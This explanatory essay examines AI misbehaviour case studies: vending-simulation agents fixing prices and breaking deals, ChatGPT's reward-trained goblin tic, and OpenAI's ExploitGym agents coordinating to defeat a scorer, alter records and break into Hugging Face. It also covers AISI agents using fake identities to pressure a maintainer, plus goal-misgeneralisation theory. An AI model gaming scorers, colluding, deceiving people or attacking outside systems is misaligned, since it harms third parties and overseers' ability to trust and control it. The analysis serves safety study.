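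In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide in either direction would occur about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to collude (by Fisher's exact test). Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to strike a deal. Andon Labs accounted for this by comparing the share of each model's emails devoted to coordination, and Fable 5's share was still more than double Opus 4.8's.

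Fable 5 colluded but still finished behind both rivals in the competitive runs. It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect, which is not necessarily the most harmful kind.

This could happen in two ways. Training may have penalised obvious fraud more reliably than quiet price-fixing, leaving the model with a habit of avoiding only the fraud. Or the model may estimate its chances of getting caught each time, as Opus 4.8 seems to have done when it considered the reporting tool. If the simulation began to audit prices, the model's behaviour would change only in the second case.

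Claude Opus 5, which Andon Labs tested in July 2026, also performed well but behaved badly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it set a new record while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, it broke 11 agreements with its competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It left Kimi K3, one of those competitors, unaware for a week that their deal was over. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Both findings could be right, because Anthropic's audits and a year of competitive vending test different things.

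The main reason for caution is that this was a simulation. Models often noted in their reasoning that the customers were not real, and a model that lies to a simulated supplier may be honest with a real one. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell simulation from reality. The models were also under unusually strong pressure. According to *Andon Labs*, a summary of the company's outside testing for Anthropic, the competitive prompt used for Mythos Preview threatened less profitable agents with shutdown.

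In the real office shop, Claudius and Seymour Cash had also come close to breaking the law, apparently without knowing it. They were ready to sign a contract locking in the price of onions for January, which a 1958 US law forbids, and Seymour Cash cancelled it as soon as an employee mentioned the law. Fable 5, by contrast, already knew that price-fixing was illegal when it went ahead.

The price-fixing is still not a clear case of a misaligned goal. The operator had told the models to make as much money as possible, and they tried to. Andon Labs objected to the means, and a specification that listed forbidden means might have prevented some of it. But Fable 5 also adopted a separate goal that nobody had assigned, controlling a competitor's supply, because that would help it make money. Sinha and colleagues call this an instrumental goal, which is a better fit than "misaligned goal".

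The models also adjusted their methods in response to their rivals, as a system pursuing an aim would. When a competitor cut its prices, Opus 4.8 wrote to warn that a price war would ruin the competitor first. It said it didn't want that for any of them and asked the competitor to raise its prices again. The musical, by contrast, had no effect on the dock, but the model still produced more like it.

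## A chatbot's growing habit of mentioning goblins

In late 2025 OpenAI noticed that ChatGPT was putting goblins and gremlins into answers that had nothing to do with them. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) quotes an example that a user reported: "because ovens are filthy little goblins." Although a chatbot has no body, this quirk is better documented than the heart eyes in Philadelphia or the hug in Xi'an. OpenAI traced it to ChatGPT's training and published the steps, whereas for the robot incidents outsiders have a video or a witness and at best a company's statement.

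### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's post *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) begins in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked it for verbal tics. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a tic as an expression that keeps recurring with little connection to what the conversation needs. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent.

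Those figures measure how much the word's use grew, not how common it was. A rise of 175 per cent means 2.75 times as many mentions of goblins, which few people would notice if the word had started out in one answer in a hundred thousand. OpenAI did not find the level especially alarming at the time.

With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed far more creatures. OpenAI investigated again and found a pattern in the chatbot's optional personalities. A user picks one to set the style of the answers, and the software then places a matching instruction, called a system prompt, in front of the conversation. PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from* gives OpenAI's figures for how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4:

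| Personality | Change in goblin mentions |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient, Professional | Fell |

The "Nerdy" prompt described a playful, wise mentor who enjoys the world's strangeness and does not take weighty subjects too seriously. The parts OpenAI published do not mention goblins.

The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all goblin mentions, about 27 times its proportional share. The other personalities produced 97.5 per cent of the responses and 33.3 per cent of the mentions, about a third of their proportional share. An average Nerdy response therefore contained roughly 78 times as many goblin mentions as an average response from the other personalities.

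OpenAI reasonably argues that a general internet fashion for goblins would have spread more evenly. But the concentration of mentions in responses with the Nerdy prompt does not by itself show that training was the cause. The prompt might have been enough to bring out goblins, or people who choose a nerdy chatbot might talk more about fantasy games. The growth between versions is better evidence that training was responsible, because an unchanged prompt could not by itself multiply the mentions by 40. Neither explanation accounts for the third of mentions that came from responses without the Nerdy prompt.

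OpenAI then looked at reinforcement learning, the part of training that uses reward signals. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to give outputs with either word higher scores in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

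This figure is the share of datasets in which answers with creatures scored better, so it doesn't measure how much better they scored. The comparison also doesn't quite isolate the effect of the word, because an answer that mentions a goblin may be livelier throughout, and the signal may have rewarded the liveliness. OpenAI could check by replacing "goblin" with "nuisance" in the same answers and scoring them again. The distinction hardly matters for how the tic spread, since training reinforced outputs containing the word either way.

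The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins also appeared without it. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For example, a rise from 10 to 40 mentions per thousand answers with the prompt would match a rise from 1 to 4 without it, since both are fourfold. OpenAI concluded that the habit had probably transferred from the Nerdy training to the model's general behaviour.

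Two counts that rise together can also have a common cause, such as a second reward signal that favoured mentions of creatures in all contexts. OpenAI would have to train a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward to rule this out, and it does not report doing so.

The figures in the table are also hard to reconcile with equal growth, since Nerdy mentions rose 40-fold while Default mentions rose by less than two thirds. The two comparisons differ, because one follows samples during training and the other compares released models in use. Ordinary uses of the word could explain much of the gap. For example, 98 of every 100 goblin mentions in Default answers might have been relevant because the user had asked about a fantasy game, leaving only two as tics. If the tics multiplied by 40 and the rest stayed the same, the total would rise from 100 to 178, or by only 78 per cent.

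### How the habit reached the next model

A model uses the same network whichever personality the user picks. Training that makes "goblin" more likely after the Nerdy prompt can also make it more likely after other prompts, unless something in training discourages it there. OpenAI writes that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that learned behaviours "stay neatly scoped" to the condition that produced them.

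The habit can also spread through training data, in a loop that OpenAI sets out in five steps:

1. The reward signal favours a playful style.
2. Some of the playful answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses that word more often in the answers it generates during training.
4. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers.
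5. The model grows more likely to use the word, and the next set of examples contains more of it.

When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

In this loop, reward makes goblins more frequent and imitation passes the higher rate on to the next model. Suppose that one answer in a thousand mentions a goblin and that a round of reward training raises this to four. A model trained to imitate those answers would start at roughly four, and a second round of the same reward would quadruple that to 16. If OpenAI removed the reward but kept the examples, the next model would still start at four. The company therefore had to deal with both, and it says it removed the reward signal and filtered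 creature words out of its training data.

OpenAI does not explain why the reward signal favoured goblins over, say, pirates. In a personal blog post, *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, andreea calls the company's argument against an internet trend as the cause reasonable but insufficient, because internet culture supplies the vocabulary. Both accounts can be true if people online made "little goblin" a familiar joke and training then rewarded it.

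Chance may also have contributed to the habit. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment in which a small language model scored its own answers from 0 to 9 and was trained on those scores. All 60 runs began with the same model and used the same prompt order, but the resulting models behaved very differently. One professed love for the universe, another became a party loyalist, and another produced hyphenated nonsense. The comparison is loose because OpenAI's model did not choose its reward in this way, but the experiment suggests that the particular quirk a training loop amplifies may have no deeper meaning.

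### An instruction that suppressed the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. About a third of the mentions had come from other personalities, so roughly that many should have remained.

OpenAI started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. It never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, yet the model mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 had without that personality. This is the best evidence that the habit had become part of the model and no longer depended on the Nerdy prompt.

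Employees noticed the mentions of goblins as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI responded by instructing the model never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, reasoned that the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without the instruction, since companies usually keep such prompts as short as possible. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes his post.

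An instruction of this kind changes the model's input but not the trained network. The ban makes the model much less likely to write "goblin", but the old tendency returns when the ban is removed. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin instructions, so any user can test this.

The ban also works only in software that includes it. Gizmodo's *Never talk about goblins* describes chat logs posted by Barron Roth, a Google employee who was running GPT-5.5 agents in OpenClaw rather than Codex. At least one agent had used the word "goblin" several times in a day. These agents presumably did not receive Codex's instruction.

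PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid" and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. That criticism is fair for GPT-5.5, but for later models OpenAI had also changed the reward and the data, which should do more than a ban. Outsiders cannot easily check whether those changes worked, because Wu and colleagues reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements of the newest models.

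Wu and colleagues also warn that banning words can change a model's wording without changing its judgments. The goblin habit probably didn't reflect a judgment. But if a developer forbids a chatbot to write "great idea", it may still endorse a terrible plan in other words.

### A habit that served no aim

Training reinforced the goblin mentions and they achieved nothing for the model, so they were a learned habit. A user asking how to clean an oven got the same advice with or without them. If the model had been pursuing an aim, such as getting users to talk about folklore, it should have tried other ways to raise the subject when an instruction ruled out goblins, but OpenAI's account includes no such attempt.

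If the chatbot had switched from goblins to imps after a ban on the word "goblin", that would not have been enough to show that it was pursuing a goal. Training had reinforced mentions of a family of creatures, so banning one word could leave the others in use. An investigator would need to see the model choose words for their effect, for instance by mentioning creatures only to users who responded to them.

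The model mentioned goblins because outputs with goblins had scored well during training, but this doesn't show that the model wanted a high score. It also mentioned goblins in ordinary conversations, where its outputs received no Nerdy score.

People can also cause a chatbot to keep returning to one subject. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok once repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, which its developer xAI attributed to an employee's "unauthorized modification", according to Mother Jones. A chatbot that behaves this way may therefore have a tampered prompt, which its developer can correct without retraining the model.

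### What else could spread this way

The essay *The goblins are the paperclips* connects the case to a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI told to make paperclips turns every available resource into them. The essay argues that the goblin habit arose without an agent or a strategy. A narrow reward favoured a shortcut, which then spread to places where the reward did not apply. The essay offers this as a reply to the common objection that such scenarios need a very sophisticated agent. The economist Joshua Gans, for example, argues that a runaway AI would hold itself back because the more powerful agents it would have to create might escape its control.

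The goblins support that modest claim, but they are much weaker evidence for the catastrophe in Bostrom's story. A model that overuses a metaphor lacks the autonomous goals and the drive to acquire resources that the catastrophe also requires, as the essay acknowledges.

The essay argues that people noticed this habit because it involved a single noun, which anyone can search for. A tendency to use tools too often or to sound too certain would be much harder to find. According to the essay, such leaks are probably far more common than the ones people notice. That is plausible, but nobody can estimate the number from one easily spotted case.

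Flattery is a more harmful habit with a similar origin. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts how an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter users so much that many found it unusable. OpenAI's standard evaluations and users' preference ratings failed to catch the problem, and the company later withdrew the update. Preference ratings are poor at detecting flattery because many people like it.

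Training for a pleasant style can also damage accuracy. Wu and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and they affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change.

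Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a habit that could make other faults harder to find. When AI agents launch other agents to review their work, they sometimes give instructions that make the review less critical. The article tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to downplay problems, which the agents learned in training and carried over to the new task. If that's right, the habit spread much as the mentions of goblins did, but with worse consequences. An agent might also give such instructions because it aims to get its work approved, and counting lenient reviews would not show which explanation is correct.

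### How much of this outsiders can check

Almost all the evidence about why the chatbot mentions goblins comes from OpenAI. Outsiders can count mentions of goblins in a model's answers and read the Codex instruction, but they cannot inspect the reward signal, the fine-tuning data or the record of responses by personality. OpenAI also chose which figures to publish. But it blamed its own training, which makes its account more credible than if it had blamed an outside cause.

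Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, saw the episode as a sign of commercial pressure. "It's a pressure cooker," he told Northeastern Global News (2026). The timing gives this some support, since OpenAI was already training GPT-5.5 before the cause of the goblin mentions in earlier models was known.

Another software fault, in a language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is closer to robotics. The model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, was released on 22 September 2026 and sometimes made the same tool call more than once in a single response. According to Wu and colleagues, Xiaomi replaced it three days later and then published a technical explanation. The repetition rates Xiaomi reported varied with the scaffold. In a robot's orchestrator, the same fault could make the robot wave twice or set off again for a table it had just visited. The replacement kept the same name,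 so a robot's operator could have seen the behaviour change overnight without having changed anything.

Tracing a learned gesture in a robot would take an extra step. Suppose engineers reward a waiter robot for lively movements in a "party mode", and it starts raising one arm during ordinary lunches. They would first have to define what counts as a raised arm, because a log of joint angles contains no word like "goblin" to search for. They could then compare the two modes and check which movements the reward favoured, as OpenAI did with words.

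## AI agents that worked together to break into another company

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were software agents taking a test, not service robots, but they too did social things that nobody had specified, such as asking strangers for help, apologising for false alarms and volunteering for risky jobs. This behaviour served an aim that OpenAI had not set, whereas the robot's musical about its failed charger got it no closer to its dock.

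The case is also unusually well documented. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and outside investigators published 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a particular flaw and had to use that flaw to get a hidden piece of data called the "flag". Under the instructions, an agent that got the flag any other way would fail. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

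Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened next. (METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models.) On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that other agents were using the same internal service for software packages. It found that it could leave messages there and posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

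Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and as ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents* points out, the effort did not improve their scores.

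An agent with a large computing budget took over the first agent's notes and began to organise the others. Some agents tried to replace their assigned programs with easier ones. Others tried to alter the records of what they had done or interfere with the scoring.

The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find information there about the scorer. On 10 July, one of them found working log-in details that somebody had left exposed online, and shared them. The next morning it found a way to get data from the company's servers, and hundreds of agents dropped their other projects. About 700 eventually took part, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been active on the message board for some hours. They gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

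The attack subsided early on 12 July, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. METR could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the following day. ITWeb reports that agents then turned back to OpenAI's own systems and continued until 19 July.

### How the investigators identified the motive

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and written reasoning. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that produced 93 of the messages and the likely source of six more. OpenAI supplied this set of transcripts after METR had said that an earlier batch of about 285 covered only around 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

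To study motives, the investigators selected the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. They had AI models label every reason that each agent gave for joining:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records from a private dataset | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or log-in details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever was available | 44 |
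| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or other agents' records. METR concluded that the attack seemed mostly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers, but OpenAI's report describes it as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

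METR's interpretation fits better with what the agents already knew. Many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, and they could calculate the flag themselves, so stealing the answer would have helped them little. They still needed a way to make the flag look honestly earned. But the two motives overlap, since an agent might want another agent's records to see how the scorer had treated that agent. METR itself found the motives hard to separate.

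The figures in the table are rough. METR did not check the labels in detail, and the labels cover only agents that joined the attack during one hour, not those that had started it. The labels also depend on the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their behaviour.

The transcripts were also too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers (an unreleased research model made up the rest). METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had given a malicious submission a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. METR noticed no instance of Sol lying in its analysis, but could not rule it out.

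OpenAI also excluded from the investigation how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and everything after 13 July. It could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says it noted in the text any removal that was important to its conclusions. One reader of the forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that OpenAI should not get full credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms.

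### Signs that the agents were pursuing a goal

Persistence alone is weak evidence of a goal. The robot with the broken charger kept trying only because its scaffold kept prompting it to. The ExploitGym agents, however, worked at cheating for days without anyone repeatedly telling them to. Agents that were running out of computing budget passed their notes to others that could continue. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work.

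The agents changed methods when one failed, which is more telling. ChatGPT's goblin habit was not flexible in this way. When Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots, they looked for ways around the block. After an experiment seemed to have permanently ended one agent's run, others warned everyone not to repeat it.

The agents' choices also depended on what they believed about the scorer. They thought an agent that had seen the flag too early would be disqualified, so they warned newcomers not to look at the calculated flag. If they had only learned a habit of grabbing answers, they would have submitted it as soon as they had it.

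The agents also divided the work. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received assignments traceable to the main organiser. The agents set up personal mailboxes and agreed on words for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. The honking robotaxis, by contrast, had formed a pattern without recognising each other as robotaxis. When warehouse robots divide work, an operator's software assigns it, whereas OpenAI had not asked these agents to cooperate.

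The strongest evidence is actions that made sense only as steps towards a result. Some agents volunteered to disable the program they needed for their own task, to see whether the system would replace it with an easier one. Others left behind automatic alerts to report how the scorer worked, though these agents would have shut down by then and could not use the information. One agent that still had a large budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment, then wrote "Sacrifice rational." To anyone watching only that agent, its early stop would have looked much like an ordinary crash.

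The agents pursued a goal as a group, but sometimes did so badly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when nobody replied. Another confidently predicted when the agents' computers would next reset, and was wrong. Many joined the attack with only a vague hope of finding something useful. METR could not determine how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

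### Fake identities in a British test

A similar but smaller incident happened later that month at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. AISI ran the test 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs, or about 8 per cent, agents took 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. We can't tell from these counts which model is more prone to such behaviour without knowing how many runs each had.

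The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reports that they created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. These identities could help the agents solve the cyber challenge only if the maintainer believed they were real and accepted the code.

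The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes. The agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and AISI began investigating after it noticed unusual data leaving its systems. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behaviour was more severe than AISI had expected.

AISI's set-up may have contributed. The institute had disabled some safeguards and deliberately given the agents internet access. According to the legal news service Out-Law, it had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do online. The missing instructions could explain why an agent treated contacting strangers as allowed, but they explain the false names less convincingly.

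### A bad test, excessive zeal or values of their own

The argument for blaming the test is that OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and no acceptable way to report that they were impossible. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian summary of a Fortune article from 16 October, describes a later analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They found that an agent received the same failing grade for admitting defeat as for getting caught cheating.

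If a pass scores 1, and failing honestly and getting caught cheating both score 0, an agent with an impossible task raises its expected score by cheating even if it expects to get away with it only one time in a hundred. If getting caught scored −1 instead, cheating would help only if the agent expected to succeed more than half the time. Knox thinks the scoring is probably one reason for the behaviour, but not the whole explanation. The scoring also matters only to an agent that is trying to score well, so the agents must have acquired that tendency in training.

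OpenAI's investigation traced some of the behaviour to training. One agent had to give a post on a practice website a particular time stamp, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent gained control of the machine, changed the time and received a positive reward. Such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. In May, two months before the attack, agents had already begun leaving each other notes when they could not reach files they needed. Those tasks were blocked too, so obstacles seem to bring out the behaviour, but it also happened outside ExploitGym.

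A more forgiving view is that the agents were just too eager to complete their assignment. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI now attributes the break-in to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

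METR later found that the agents often recognised the attack as outside their task, though nothing suggests they wanted to damage Hugging Face. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. An agent that believes its task is impossible can no longer be pursuing that task, and these agents instead pursued a passing score by means their instructions had ruled out.

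That makes it a misaligned goal in the narrow sense, and a clearer case than that of the price-fixing shop models, whose operator had told them to maximise profit. A goal can be misaligned in this sense even if the agents bore no malice and would not have had the goal outside the test.

The agents helped each other to their own detriment. This is the best evidence that they had values of their own, because a wish to pass their own tasks cannot explain it. They also had scruples, but applied them selectively. One agent asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as manipulating a person, and the first obeyed, although both were using a computer that agents had hacked.

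Much of the helpfulness may have been a learned habit. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this carried over to the improvised message board. The volunteers also often had little to lose, because many thought the scorer would fail them anyway. For both reasons, their behaviour is weaker evidence of loyalty than the word "sacrifice" suggests.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. ITWeb objects to calling the agents "rogue" because they earned no money and bought no computing power, so they could not have kept themselves running. Both can be right, because agents that depend on their operator for electricity can still break into another company.

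When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers get, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell more than a hundredfold. Their behaviour therefore depended heavily on how OpenAI had set them up. However, a prompt can suppress a tendency without removing it, as the ban on goblins did.

Another test could let agents report that a task is impossible and give them credit when they are right. If they took that option and left other companies alone, the original test would deserve much more of the blame. Nobody can currently try this on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers cannot use the model either.

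## Why such incidents are hard to classify

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had about 1,300 transcripts but still found two of the agents' motives hard to separate. The operator of a delivery robot usually has only a short video and some logs. Better records would help, but one behaviour can serve many goals, the usual names for causes overlap, and a single blunder can look just like a deliberate act. Similar cases are also hard to look up by cause, because public registers sort events by the harm they did.

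### One behaviour fits many goals

Suppose a hospital courier robot stops whenever a child waves at it, though nobody asked it to. The nurses think it likes children. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) contains a proof that explains why the stops alone cannot show whether they are right.

They wanted to know whether a machine could work out what people want by watching them, but the core of their argument applies to anything that acts. They split behaviour into two parts. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number for how much the agent wants it. (This is different from the reward signal in training, which may or may not match what the system ends up wanting.) A planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and it includes every bias and mistake the agent has. The agent's policy, π, is what it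 does in every situation, and it equals the planner applied to the reward function:

π = p(R)

An observer sees only the robot's behaviour (π) and has to work out both its goals (R) and how it turns those goals into actions (p). Many combinations of the two could produce the same behaviour, just as many pairs of numbers add up to ten.

The courier's policy is to stop when a child waves and drive on otherwise. Three planner-reward pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann describe all produce it:

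| Robot | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Fond | Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for stopping at a wave or driving on otherwise, 0 for anything else |
| Perverse | Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for stopping at a wave or driving on otherwise, 0 for anything else |
| Indifferent | Ignores rewards and follows a fixed rule | 0 for everything |

When a child waves, the fond robot values stopping at 1 and driving on at 0, and it stops because it picks the option with the higher value. The perverse robot hates stopping for children and values it at −1, but it picks the option with the lower value, so it also stops every time. The indifferent robot doesn't want anything.

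For any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. The stops are therefore compatible with a robot whose goal is to deliver blood samples on time, to block corridors or to be admired.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the perverse robot, however absurd it seems. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every pair has to contain enough information to generate the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The three pairs in the table add only a line or two to the policy, so they are about as simple as a pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also adds very little to the program's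 length, so simplicity cannot even separate the fond robot from the perverse one.

The explanation a sensible person would give is probably longer. For example, a description of a human shopper's wants and biases would have to include how much an irrelevant number changes the price they will pay, and why it affects them more for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture based on examples. The result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, because someone could design one that makes their favourite explanation very short.

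No operator would seriously consider the perverse robot, but more believable pairs of goal and planning can also produce the same stops. The courier may plan well and aim to get children's attention, which would be a misaligned goal. Or it may aim only to deliver parcels without hitting anyone, but overestimate the chance that a waving child will run in front of it. In that case, its goal is fine and its estimate of risk needs correcting.

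Real operators see a robot in a small sample of situations and use its supposed goal to predict what it will do in the rest. An attention-seeking courier robot might start taking detours past the playroom, while an overcautious one would avoid it. This difference would not matter to an operator who already knew what the robot would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume their observer does.

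Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. A robot's operator has better grounds for such assumptions than a person watching a stranger. If engineers wrote the courier's planner to choose the route with the shortest expected delay, and tests show that it does, the operator can rule out the perverse and indifferent explanations. This works less well for a learned policy, in which a single network contains both the goals and the planning, and nobody wrote either.

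An operator can also intervene, for instance by putting the waving child behind a closed glass door. A robot that stops to avoid a collision should then drive on, while one that stops to get attention should still stop. But a robot that stops might still be trying to avoid a collision and have failed to detect the glass, as Serve's robot apparently did at the bus shelter in Chicago. Armstrong and Mindermann argue more generally that watching an agent in enough different settings can reveal its goal if it always acts optimally, but not necessarily if its planner may be flawed.

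Diagnosis therefore requires both interventions and assumptions. The glass door distinguishes between the two explanations only if the operator has checked that the courier can detect it. Diagnosis is still possible despite the theorem, but any claim about a robot's goals depends on an assumption about how well it perceives and plans, and people who report odd robot behaviour rarely state that assumption.

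### "Training" and "goal" answer different questions

"It's a training problem" and "it has the wrong goal" can both be true of an odd robot, though people often treat them as rival explanations. Training is where the behaviour came from, and a goal is one thing the system may have learned from it. For example, training gave ChatGPT its goblin habit, and it gave the ExploitGym agents the goal of a passing score, which they pursued by forbidden means.

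The best-known demonstration that correct training can produce a wrong goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels in which the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else scored. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

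This is goal misgeneralisation, because going right had coincided with getting the coin throughout training. An engineer would find no fault in the reward signal, which rewarded exactly what the designers wanted. In the goblin case, the signal itself tended to favour the odd words. A hospital courier robot could go wrong as the game agent did if the nurses' station had been at the end of the corridor in every training run. In a new building, it might drive competently past the station and wait at the fire exit.

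As in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the agent's behaviour fitted more than one aim. It might have been trying to go right or trying to reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so it was not aiming for the wall.

The agent's network also had a second part, the critic, which estimated future reward. Its estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chose the moves and the part that estimated their value had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Even in a simple game, then, there may be no single goal that the agent was pursuing.

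In another of their experiments, an agent had to collect keys and use them to open chests, and it scored only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were now useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. This behaviour would pass for a harmless quirk, but it has a clear origin in training, and it is reasonable to call it a learned goal.

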